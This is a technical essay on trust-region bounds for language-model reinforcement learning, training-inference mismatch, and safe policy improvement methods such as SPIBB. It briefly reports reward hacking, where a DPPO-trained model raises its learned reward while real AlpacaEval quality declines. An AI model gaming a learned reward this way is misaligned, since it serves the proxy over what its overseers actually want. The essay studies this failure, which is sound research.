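A language model that writes an answer of T tokens makes T decisions. In training on mathematics problems, a program usually checks only the finished answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This reward is not discounted, so the effective horizon 1/(1 − g) is infinite and the discounted trust-region bounds don't apply. Answers often run to thousands of tokens, so any bound that grows with T² seems too loose to be useful. But having a single reward at the end allows a much simpler bound.

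### The whole answer as one decision

If the whole answer counts as one decision with an outcome between 0 and 1, the single-decision bound gives

|change in expected reward| ≤ TV between whole answers ≤ √(K/2),

where K is the KL between the two policies' distributions over whole answers. By the chain rule, K is the expected sum of the KLs at the individual tokens.

If no token's KL exceeds 0.0001 nats and T is 4,096, K is at most 0.41 and the expected reward can fall by at most 0.45. Li and colleagues use these figures as the running example in their paper on trust region masking. They also assume that K is 0.01, which means that most tokens have a KL far below the maximum. The expected reward can then fall by at most 0.07, so a model that solved 60% of its problems would still solve at least 53%.

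Output length affects this limit only through K, the KL divergence over the whole output. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once K reaches 2 nats. That is an average of about 0.0005 nats per token for a 4,096-token output and 0.00012 for a 16,384-token output.

### What the surrogate leaves out

The direct bound limits losses but can't show that an update has improved the model. Trust-region methods try to show this with a surrogate. For an answer written by the old policy, let r_t be the new policy's probability for token t divided by the old policy's. The whole answer has become r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T times as likely, so

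true change = average of reward × (r_1 × … × r_T − 1),

surrogate = average of reward × ((r_1 − 1) + … + (r_T − 1)),

with both averages over the old policy's answers. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact difference between the two. If two tokens each become 10% likelier, the pair becomes 21% likelier and the surrogate counts 20%. If all 4,096 tokens of an answer become 0.1% likelier, the answer becomes 60 times as likely, but the surrogate treats it as about five times as likely.

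Training could avoid this error by keeping the products. *EPIC* (2026) weights each token's advantage by the product of the ratios up to that token, which gives the exact change in expected reward. But a product of thousands of ratios varies enormously from one answer to the next. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single-token ratios for this reason, despite the error.

The surrogate error is the true change minus the surrogate. It can be large when the outcome loss is small, or small when the loss is large. Suppose the old policy is always right, and the new one writes the same text but changes the last token to a wrong answer. The loss is 1, the largest possible, but the surrogate error is zero because only one ratio has changed. Suppose instead that the new policy has a 0.001 chance at each token of making a mistake that ruins the answer. Over 4,096 tokens, the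 true loss is 0.98. The surrogate gives a loss of 4.1, which is above the maximum of 1, so the surrogate error is 3.1.

### Limits on the surrogate error

Qi and colleagues split the error into one term per token. Each term multiplies (r_t − 1) by the product of all later ratios minus 1. The first factor has an average size of twice the TV at that token, and the second an average size of twice the TV between the two policies' continuations from there. With rewards between 0 and 1, therefore,

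surrogate error ≤ 4 × expected sum, over tokens, of (TV at the token) × (largest TV between continuations).

If e is the TV at the worst token, two continuations of T − t tokens differ by at most (T − t) × e, and summing over tokens gives a limit of 2T(T − 1)e². Because no TV exceeds 1, another limit is 4 times the expected sum of the token TVs. Qi and colleagues call this sum the average token-level divergence, but *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that it is a total over the answer. With an average TV of 0.001 per token and 4,096 tokens, the limit is 16.4, whereas using the average instead of the total would give 0.004.

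Li and colleagues tighten the continuation factor. If k is the largest KL at any token, the KL between two continuations is at most (T − t) × k, and Pinsker's inequality limits their TV to √((T − t)k/2). This limit grows with the square root of the remaining length because the KLs are added before the root is taken. At each position, their adaptive bound multiplies the average TV by the smallest of the three limits on the continuations, and it then sums these products. If we replace the average TV with its largest value and use only the square-root limit, the sum grows with T^1.5, which is the Pinsker-marginal bound.

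The mixed bound starts from the performance difference lemma. The error comes from using the old policy's partial texts in place of the new policy's. At any token, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2e in absolute value, and the TV between the two policies' distributions of partial texts is at most W, the TV between their distributions of whole answers. Summing over the T tokens gives a bound of 4TeW, which grows only linearly in T if e and W stay fixed.

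The table gives the limits at T = 4,096, k = 0.0001 and K = 0.01. The limits in the first column of values use e and W derived from the KLs by Pinsker's inequality, and those in the second use smaller, assumed values, e = 0.005 and W = 0.05.

| Bound | Formula for small divergences | From KL alone | With smaller TVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2T(T − 1)e² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Classical, with each TV capped at 1 | no simple formula | 114 | 80 |
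| Pinsker-marginal | (8/3) × T^1.5 × e√(k/2) | 35 | 25 |
| Mixed | 4TeW | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive | depends on each position's TV | at most 35 | at most 25 |

The low values for the mixed bound depend on the assumption that K is 0.01. If every token had a KL of 0.0001, K would be 0.41 and the mixed bound would rise to 52, which is worse than the Pinsker-marginal bound.

### Can these limits guarantee an improvement?

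Li and colleagues call their guarantee non-vacuous. The mixed bound of 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677, but it is still more than four times the maximum reward. The constants are slightly larger than necessary. The advantages in any one context span at most 1, so we can replace 2e by e and halve the mixed bound to about 2, which still exceeds 1. But a surrogate error can also exceed 1, as the 0.001 example showed, so a bound above 1 could still be useful.

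The bound guarantees an improvement only when the surrogate is larger than the limit on its error. At these values it never is. The advantages along an answer add up to its reward minus the expected reward, so under the old policy their average squares sum to the variance of the reward, which is at most ¼. In a context with average squared advantage V, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the Hellinger distance together limit the new policy's expected advantage to √(8V × KL) + 2 × KL. Adding this up over the answer gives

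surrogate ≤ √(8 × ¼ × K) + 2K,

or about 0.16 when K is 0.01. No policy that satisfies the table's assumptions can therefore have a surrogate anywhere near 4.1, or even near 2.

The same calculation gives a better limit on the error. The direct bound keeps the true change within 0.07 of zero, and the surrogate is within 0.17 of zero, so they differ by at most 0.24 for any T. This still doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate can't reach 0.24. The mixed bound in its KL form can guarantee an improvement only if the worst token's KL is below about 1/(2T²), which is 0.00000003 at 4,096 tokens.

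The surrogate bounds do no better here at limiting outcome loss. For an update with a positive surrogate, the mixed bound limits the loss to 4.1, while the direct bound limits it to 0.07.

### Worst tokens and early tokens

A small KL over the whole answer doesn't limit the KL at the worst token, as the courier's rarely visited junction showed. Bounds on the surrogate error that shrink with the square of the divergence therefore need the divergence at the worst token. Li and colleagues argue that every bound on the surrogate error does, but Qi and colleagues' second form needs only the expected sum. The direct bound also needs only a total over the answer, so neither requires a search through all possible texts for the worst context.

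*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also takes account of a token's position, showing that the coefficient on each token's TV is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In an answer of 4,096 tokens, a change at the first token can count over 40 times as much as the same change at token 4,000. The paper's method sets tighter limits on early tokens and also limits the average TV over every prefix. If no token's TV exceeds 0.005 and the prefix averages stay below 0.001, the classical limit of 839 falls to 168, though it still grows with T². In the paper's tests, the method had the best average scores on recent competition mathematics problems across several model sizes.

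### Why clipping ratios doesn't limit divergence

PPO uses the ratio r_t for the token sampled from the old policy instead of measuring the divergence at each token. If the ratio has already left a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO removes the incentive to push it further out. TV is half the average of |r_t − 1| under the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates an average over the whole vocabulary from one token.

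PPO's clipping slows harmless changes to rare tokens and permits large changes to common ones. Qi and colleagues give an example of each. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability changes by less than 0.01. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although the TV is at least 0.19.

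Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead blocks an update when it would push the token's probability ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence already exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate compares only the probability of the written token under the two policies. It never exceeds the true total variation (TV) distance, but it can miss a change completely. For example, if the written token stays at 50% while the other 50% moves from one alternative to another, the estimate is zero but the TV is 0.5. Another version takes more computation and also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, which covered 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run. The two versions performed about equally well.

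Blocking an update for one token also doesn't undo existing divergence, and updates for other tokens can still increase it because they change the same weights.

### Different software, different policies

The old and new policies may differ even before an update. Most training systems generate text with an inference engine optimised for speed, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with a separate training engine. The same weights give slightly different probabilities in the two engines. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to differences in their numerical precision, low-level code and order of addition. Dividing by the inference engine's probability corrects for the choice of the next token, but not for the text before it.

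Most of these differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that both engines compute for one sentence, using the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probabilities are nearly identical for most words, but after "The problem states", the most likely continuation is "that" in the inference engine and a colon and a new line in the training engine. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding error can change which subnetworks process a token. Li and colleagues give an example of a token whose probability is 0.9 in one engine and 0.001 in the other.

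The zero-mismatch study tested whether such differences matter by using an inference engine built to match the training engine's probabilities exactly. With ordinary vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching engine in an otherwise identical setup, the reward reached 0.753. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) also reports faster learning and higher rewards when the KL divergence between the engines is exactly zero.

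The KL in the training log can stay low despite the problem. In another run of the zero-mismatch study, with a smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps while the KL estimates stayed nearly flat. Those estimates compared the training engine's probabilities before and after each update, although the inference engine had generated the text. They also covered only one update at a time, so hundreds of small changes could add up without raising the estimates.

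Old weights are another source of mismatch, because many systems keep generating text with an earlier version of the model while training continues. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find that the numerical mismatch stays roughly constant, while the mismatch from old weights biases each update, which widens the mismatch further. They trained a small model on an arithmetic game for 40 steps and corrected each token with its ratio, capped at 2. Accuracy reached 46.5% without mismatch, 43.2% when the text came from a low-precision copy of the current model, and only 20.9% when the text came from the initial weights throughout. With a larger model, some runs collapsed with no warning sign in the KL measured on the old model's own texts. This resembles the courier's ford example, where the damage happened in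 states that the reference never visits.

### Dropping whole answers

Trust region masking, the method of Li and colleagues, discards a whole answer from the update if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The theorem requires the KL to stay within that threshold in every context that can occur, but the mask checks only the texts that the old policy wrote. The mask removes an answer only when this condition has already failed. The bound doesn't apply if the condition fails in any context, however few answers the mask removes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the share of accepted answers as a diagnostic.

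They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the condition everywhere:

true change ≥ masked surrogate − error limit for accepted answers − share rejected − W.

The direct bound guarantees that the change is at least −W, so this bound improves on it only if the masked surrogate exceeds the error limit plus the share rejected. At the suggested minimum acceptance rate of 70%, the share rejected is 0.3. The error limit can also be enormous. If accepted answers may have ratios that differ from 1 by up to about 1% at every token, the limit contains a factor of e^41 at 4,096 tokens.

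Checking the worst token also removes a larger share of long answers than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps about 90% of answers with 1,000 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. Hu and colleagues avoid this by testing the average over the answer. Li and colleagues also propose length-neutral versions, with weaker guarantees.

### The training runs

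Li and colleagues tested masking on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on competition mathematics and evaluated on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). PPO's clipping led to a larger mismatch between the engines and a lower score than correcting with token ratios alone. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 nats on the worst token or 0.001 nats on the average. With limits twice as loose, training was stable only when both rules were used together.

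Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed. DPPO came close to 100%, but it collapsed when they measured divergence from the probabilities recomputed by the training engine instead of the probabilities that had generated the text.

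They then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilise an unconstrained method. It was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in an answer with a below-average reward. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates were of the harmful kind, so they could easily have gone unnoticed in an average over all tokens.

In five larger experiments, with Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than two common alternatives. One was a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which clips ratios as PPO does but compares each answer with others to the same prompt. This version collapsed in one of the five experiments.

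The bounds can't explain this stability. At 4,096 tokens and a worst-token KL of 0.05 nats, Li and colleagues' best general limit on the surrogate error can be as high as 2,600. Qi and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens in their largest runs and mostly used a TV threshold of 0.2. Even if no token exceeded that threshold, the second form of their bound would allow an error of 13,000. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates and raised its average AIME accuracy from 21.7% to 33.7%. They discarded answers with an estimated average KL above 0.005, but at that value their bound is about 84,000 for 4,096 tokens.

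A more likely explanation is that the masks remove a few destructive updates and the remaining errors rarely combine in the worst possible way. Such errors can still take a long time to appear. In Hu and colleagues' runs, accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates without the test on whole answers, but kept improving with it.

Other outcomes can get worse even when training is stable. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a learned reward model's scores. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a baseline model. After 150 steps, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59% to 81%. By step 450, the learned reward had climbed from 51 to 70, but the later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking. Like other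 trust regions, DPPO's doesn't limit the total drift from the initial model.

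## Safe policy improvement by falling back on the baseline

A trust region sets the same limit on change whether the data about a decision are plentiful or scarce. It would let a courier who has driven one road ten thousand times and another only twice shift as much probability to either. Safe policy improvement accounts for the amount of data. Its best-known method lets the new policy change completely where there are enough data and makes it copy the reference policy, which researchers in this area call the baseline, everywhere else.

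### One dataset and no trials

A program has to find a better policy than the baseline from a fixed dataset of the baseline's past runs, without trying any new policy out. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions devices that engineers can't update quickly, and crops and clinical treatments whose results take years to appear. In these cases, a bad policy could do harm for a long time before anyone replaced it.

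The safety requirement contains an acceptable loss, z, and an acceptable probability of failure, d:

with probability at least 1 − d, return of the new policy ≥ return of the baseline − z.

The probability is over the datasets that the baseline might have produced. If d is 0.05, at most one in twenty of them leads to a policy more than z worse than the baseline. Keeping the baseline always meets this requirement, so the hard part is improving on the baseline while still meeting it.

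The obvious method, which is to estimate a model of the environment from the data and compute the best policy for that model, is unreliable when some actions are rare in the data. The estimated probability of each next state is the share of times it followed a given action in a given state. If a courier has tried an alley twice and found it clear both times, the alley is always clear in the model, and the best policy for the model may use it every day. The more rare actions there are, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck.

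### Copy, then optimise

Laroche and colleagues call their method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each state–action pair occurs in the dataset.
2. Mark every pair with a count below some threshold N as uncertain, and give uncertain actions exactly the baseline's probability.
3. Starting from the baseline, compute the current policy's values in the estimated model.
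4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value, then return to step 3 until the policy stops changing.

The paper has an example with one state and four actions, presented here as four roads at a junction. The last column is for a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it.

| Road | Value in the model | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
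|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | scarce | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| B | $2 | plentiful | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | $3 | plentiful | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| D | $4 | scarce | 20% | 20% | 20% |

SPIBB leaves the probabilities of A and D unchanged and moves all of B's probability to C, which raises the average value in the model from $2.60 to $3.00. An unrestricted program would always take D, but D's estimated value of $4 is based on only a few trips.

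The new policy isn't very close to the baseline. The TV at this junction is 0.4, and the KL is 0.59 nats from the new policy to the baseline and infinite in the other direction. If the baseline took C only 1% of the time but all four roads had enough data, SPIBB could move even further and take C every time, with a TV of 0.99 and a density ratio of 100. Whether such a change is safe depends entirely on the quality of the data about it.

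### Where the guarantee comes from

The guarantee relies on the model's predictions for whole runs, even though the model may be badly wrong about uncertain pairs. This works because all the policies that SPIBB considers take uncertain actions with the same probabilities, so the proof can treat those actions as part of the environment, like the traffic. At each junction, the courier takes an uncertain road with a fixed probability, and the policy chooses a road only if the courier doesn't. The stretch from one choice to the next may include several uncertain roads, but the dataset has many examples of the whole stretch, because the courier drove it in the same way under the baseline. The proof therefore requires that the data was collected using the baseline.

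For the well-sampled pairs, let t be a limit on the TV between the estimated and true distributions of the next state. This TV is the largest error on any set of next states, and with 25 states there are 2^25 such sets for each pair. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated probability of one set after N visits is off by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Adding this up over all sets and pairs, and setting the total to d, gives

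t = √(L/(2N)), where L = ln(2 × states × actions × 2^states/d).

The single-decision bound now applies to the environment's choice of next state. If V is the largest absolute return, returns have a range of 2V, so a wrong next-state distribution changes the expected future return by at most 2Vt. The proof allows as much again for errors in the estimated rewards, and the errors add up over the effective horizon. The model's prediction for any allowed policy is therefore off by at most 4Vt/(1 − g). It could be too high for the new policy and too low for the baseline, which doubles the possible error. With probability at least 1 − d,

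outcome loss ≤ 8Vt/(1 − g) − gain predicted by the model.

The predicted gain can't be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose.

With V fixed, the possible loss grows in proportion to the effective horizon. If every step can earn a reward, V also grows with the horizon, so the loss can grow with the square of the horizon, as in the worst cases for divergence limits. Returns also have to be bounded, because a dataset can miss rare but enormous losses.

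### Millions of visits

Suppose there are 25 states and 4 actions, with g = 0.95, V = 1, z = 0.1 and d = 0.05. Then L is 25.6. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier theorem by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, which lets the policy change everywhere but requires

N = 8V²L/(z²(1 − g)²) = 8 × 25.6/(0.01 × 0.0025) ≈ 8.2 million

visits to every pair. If a courier reaches a junction once a shift and takes the shortcut there one time in ten, that means 82 million shifts, or about 225,000 years of daily work.

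SPIBB needs enough visits only to the state-action pairs whose probabilities it changes. But the 8 in the formula becomes 32, so the threshold is about 33 million visits if we ignore the predicted gain. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this factor of four.

The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20. With a threshold of 10, the formula for t gives 1.13, although no TV can exceed 1, and the limit on the loss is 181 before subtracting the predicted gain. In the main test, the baseline's return was 0.4 and no return could be negative, so the largest possible loss was 0.4. The theorem is vacuous at these thresholds, so only the experiments can justify using them.

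### The 2019 experiments

The main test was a five-by-five grid in which a program had to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move went in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The best possible policy had a return of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy with each method and computed each policy's true return. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

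Optimising the estimated model without restrictions beat the baseline on average, but the worst runs were far below it, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large dataset might contain them only once or twice. A competing method that subtracted a penalty for rarely seen actions performed excellently on average, but its worst runs were bad on small datasets. It also needed careful tuning. A penalty setting of 0.003 worked well, but 0.002 was too low to make a difference, and 0.004 was so high that the policy stayed in the middle of the grid instead of heading for the goal.

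SPIBB's worst runs performed at least as well as the baseline, except for slight losses at low thresholds with only ten recorded trajectories. Raising the threshold to 20 made SPIBB more cautious, but it still came close to the best policy on large datasets.

The second test used randomly generated problems and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, unrestricted optimisation and the penalty method did best, even in the worst runs, while SPIBB stayed too close to the baseline on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs. We'd expect this from a method that copies the baseline where data are scarce. SPIBB is therefore most useful when the baseline is already hard to beat.

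Laroche and colleagues also deliberately violated the proof's condition by collecting the grid data with a policy that moved at random. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 or fewer trajectories.

Counting visits is impossible when states are continuous, so the test on a simulated helicopter used a count of similar states, weighted by distance. A standard deep-learning method did much worse than the baseline. With the SPIBB rule added, the method beat the baseline on average at any threshold of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The rule has since spread to other problems. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses it to compute strategies for games. A player's new strategy copies the old one in situations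 that the recorded games hardly cover.

### Changing uncertain actions a little

The variant in the last column of the table has no guarantee, because it can drop an uncertain action after a few unlucky tries. Suppose the baseline takes a bridge 10% of the time, and the bridge is worth $50 more than the alternative. If the only three recorded crossings hit traffic jams, SPIBB still takes the bridge 10% of the time, but the variant stops taking it and loses an average of $5 per visit to the junction.

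In the grid tests, the variant nevertheless did better than SPIBB, and its worst runs were safer. Good baselines tend to choose good actions often, so an action that is rare in the data is probably worse than average. When the data came from random moves, rarity no longer indicated a worse action, and SPIBB did slightly better.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Each action has an error estimate e, which shrinks with the square root of its visits, and in every state the policy has to satisfy

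sum over actions of e × |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ budget.

This resembles a trust region whose size depends on the data. The method was presented as provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the main proof rests on an assumption that often fails. The assumption is that the average error estimate at the next step is less than 1/g times the current one, where g is the discount factor. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the visits split between them, and the average error estimate there is at least √2 (about 1.41) times as large, while the limit at g = 0.95 is only 1.05. On randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset that met the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

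They repaired the method by adding a condition. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline, judged by the average return that the baseline actually went on to earn after each action. These averages can differ from the true values by up to e × G, where G is the largest absolute return, so the budget limits the hidden loss in each state to budget × G. By the performance difference lemma,

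outcome loss ≤ budget × G/(1 − g)

with probability at least 1 − d, provided that the recorded returns are independent.

In the example with 25 states and G = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005. The policy may then move 0.6% of its probability between two actions if each has 100 visits, 6% if each has 10,000, and 61% if each has a million. SPIBB's theorem would require 33 million visits before allowing any change. The repaired theorem needs less data because it relies on one average per pair, the baseline's return, instead of a distribution of next states.

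Even so, Scholl and colleagues conclude that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. When they tuned the repaired method for performance, the best settings had d = 1, where the guarantee is empty because it holds with a probability of at least zero. The best-performing SPIBB method in their tests was another heuristic without a guarantee, which counted only increases in probability against the budget.

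### Fewer visits for the same guarantee

Most of L in the 25-state example comes from the 2^25 possible sets of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this term by breaking each step into a series of yes/no questions. The first is whether the next state is state 1, the second is whether it is state 2 if it isn't state 1, and so on. There are more questions than there were state-action pairs, but each has only two answers and their number enters L only through a logarithm, so L becomes ln(8 × states² × actions²/d). The transformation is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself doesn't change.

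When there are only two possible answers, a tighter calculation based on the beta distribution can also replace Hoeffding's inequality. The table shows how many million visits each pair needs, using the other numbers from the example and making no allowance for the predicted gain.

| States | Original SPIBB theorem | Yes/no questions | With the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 18 | 13 |
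| 100 | 101 | 22 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 28 | 22 |

The requirement now hardly depends on the number of states, but Wienhöft and colleagues still call it infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they therefore chose a threshold as before, calculated the loss it allowed, and found the lower threshold that allowed the same loss under the new theorems. With this lower threshold, SPIBB needed about half as much data to start improving on the baseline on the five-by-five grid.

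Engineers can also reduce the amount of data needed by using what they already know about the environment. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) considers environments where several state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities. For example, if a van has the same chance of skidding on every icy road, trips on all these roads can be counted together. Engelen and colleagues also remove any action that would earn less reward with the best possible luck afterwards than another action would with the worst. This check uses the rewards and the possible transitions, but no recorded data.

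The experiments included 1,024 trials of each method on five simulated problems, mostly with a threshold of 200. Pooling the counts reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions had a similar effect in two of the problems and none in the other three. A more exact way of finding useless actions was too slow. One solver took six hours to show that a single pair could not be removed.

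Pooling also made some of the worst runs worse, because one unlucky estimate affects many decisions. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses stayed within the guarantee, but the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895 in a taxi simulation. In rock-paper-scissors, it allowed a loss of 41 with a threshold of 200 visits and 19 with a threshold of 1,000. The allowed loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so reducing it to 1 would take a threshold of around 360,000 visits.

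### When the baseline itself is unsafe

SPIBB copies the baseline's rare mistakes because the dataset contains few examples of them. If the old courier occasionally drives the wrong way down a one-way street, the new courier will do so at exactly the same rate. This is acceptable only if the baseline's accident rate was already acceptable.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the baseline is safe and add a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions. The designer must specify which states are unsafe, which states are goals and which transitions are possible. The program uses the dataset to compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. It then finds the highest probability, within those intervals, that an action leads to an unsafe state before a goal, assuming the safest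 choices afterwards. The shield removes the action if this probability is too high, for instance above 20%. The program splits the baseline's probability for removed actions equally among the remaining ones, and SPIBB then improves on this shielded baseline.

With high probability over datasets, every action that the shield allows leaves a sufficiently safe way to continue. But the policy doesn't have to continue that way, and the shield doesn't count risks already taken. Suppose a courier passes ten junctions, each with a safe road and a risky road that has a 15% chance of a crash. If the limit on the chance of a crash is 20%, the shield allows the risky road every time, because the courier could take only safe roads afterwards, which would keep the risk from that junction onward at 15%. A courier who takes all ten risky roads has about an 80% chance of crashing.

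Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems with up to 118,000 states, using 1,000 runs and thresholds of 3 or 7 visits. Shielding helped most with small datasets. In the largest problem, a simplified Pacman game, the average return of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

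Part of this advantage comes from the designer's list of possible transitions and unsafe states, which ordinary SPIBB doesn't use. In the randomly generated problems, which have 50 states, a state-action pair needs about 480 visits before the interval for a transition probability narrows to ten percentage points either side. After three visits the interval still covers everything from 0 to 1, so the shield's assessment of that action depends only on the designer's list. The tests also used a baseline estimated from the data, which *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) had already shown to be possible for SPIBB.

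### Testing the finished policy

Designers can leave the search unrestricted and test the policy a program proposes on recorded runs. The usual tool is importance sampling, which weights the return of each recorded run by the product of the probability ratios between the new policy and the baseline. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. In high-confidence policy improvement, the program adopts the new policy if a lower confidence limit on this estimate exceeds the baseline's return, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

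The test needs no model of the environment and no finite list of states, but the weights vary enormously over long runs, as they do for long language-model answers. If our 90/10 courier switches to 80/20 at a hundred junctions, the weight of a shift averages 1, but its square averages 1.111^100, or about 38,000. We would need about 3.8 million shifts to estimate even this known average with a standard error of 0.1. With two hundred junctions, we would need about 140 billion.

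*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the squared error can grow as fast as 2^H with the horizon H, even if each reward is weighted only by the ratios up to its own step. A common version that rescales the weights can also need on the order of 2^H runs. This is because long recorded runs may rarely match the new policy. If the baseline chooses evenly between two actions and the new policy always takes the first, only about one in a million recorded runs matches the new policy over 20 decisions. The paper also shows that the exponent shrinks if the policies choose between fixed routines instead of single actions. With routines of at least ten steps, it falls from H to H/10. SPIBB's theorem avoids exponential growth in the horizon, but its data requirement starts in the millions.

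For single decisions, importance sampling needs much less data. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the data include every action at least 10% of the time, about 15,000 recorded decisions are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy's average outcome is no more than 0.1 below its estimate. This holds only if the policy was chosen using other data. Otherwise, the program may have chosen it because its estimate was too high by chance. Researchers often use half of the data to choose a policy and the other half to test it, which leaves less data for each step.

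*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data for both steps. It adds random noise to the selection, so that no single record has much influence on which policy is chosen, and widens the confidence limits to cover the remaining influence. The method can also protect several outcomes at once. In a test on personalised text messages at a technology company, where a policy might raise user retention but also the cost of messages, it increased the rate of finding acceptable policies by up to 300% compared with other methods that had the same guarantee.

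*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines a test with the fallback rule. The learner can decline to choose an action, in which case the baseline chooses. The method then uses a separate part of the data to test whether the combined policy beats the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

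## When the reference is only a model of the trusted policy

So far, we have measured divergence from a policy whose results we already accept, but often nobody can compute that policy's probabilities. If the trusted policy is a group of human couriers, we have records of their driving but no formula for how likely they were to take each road. Engineers therefore train a model to imitate the couriers and measure the new policy's divergence from that model. The same applies to language models, where people wrote the text and the reference is a network trained to predict it.

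When the reference is an imitator of the trusted policy, we know the trusted policy's outcomes but can only measure how far the new policy is from the imitator. Training makes the KL from the trusted policy to the imitator small, but a guarantee for rare disasters depends on the KL from the new policy to the trusted one.

### Small KLs don't add up

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a coin example to show that this last KL can be infinite while the other two are as small as we like. The trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads, while the imitator and the new policy are identical coins with a tiny chance of heads.

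In the courier example, suppose the imitator is our earlier driver, who goes the wrong way down a one-way street 1% of the time, which the humans never do. Suppose also that the new policy copies the imitator exactly. Then the KL from the new policy to the imitator is zero. As before, the KL from the humans to the imitator is about 0.01, while the KL from the new policy to the humans is infinite.

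This happens because training minimises the KL from the trusted policy to the imitator, which penalises new behaviour only weakly. A general lemma in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) states that if a policy follows the original with probability 1 − e and does something new with probability e, the KL from the original to this mixture is at most about e, however strange the new behaviour is.

We can write the missing quantity exactly:

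KL from new to trusted = KL from new to imitator + average of ln(imitator/trusted) under the new policy.

Fitting the recordings controls a log ratio averaged over the trusted policy's actions, but the last term is an average over the new policy's actions. The new policy may concentrate on actions whose probability the imitator overestimates. If the imitator never made an action more than M times as likely as the trusted policy does, the last term would be at most ln M, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

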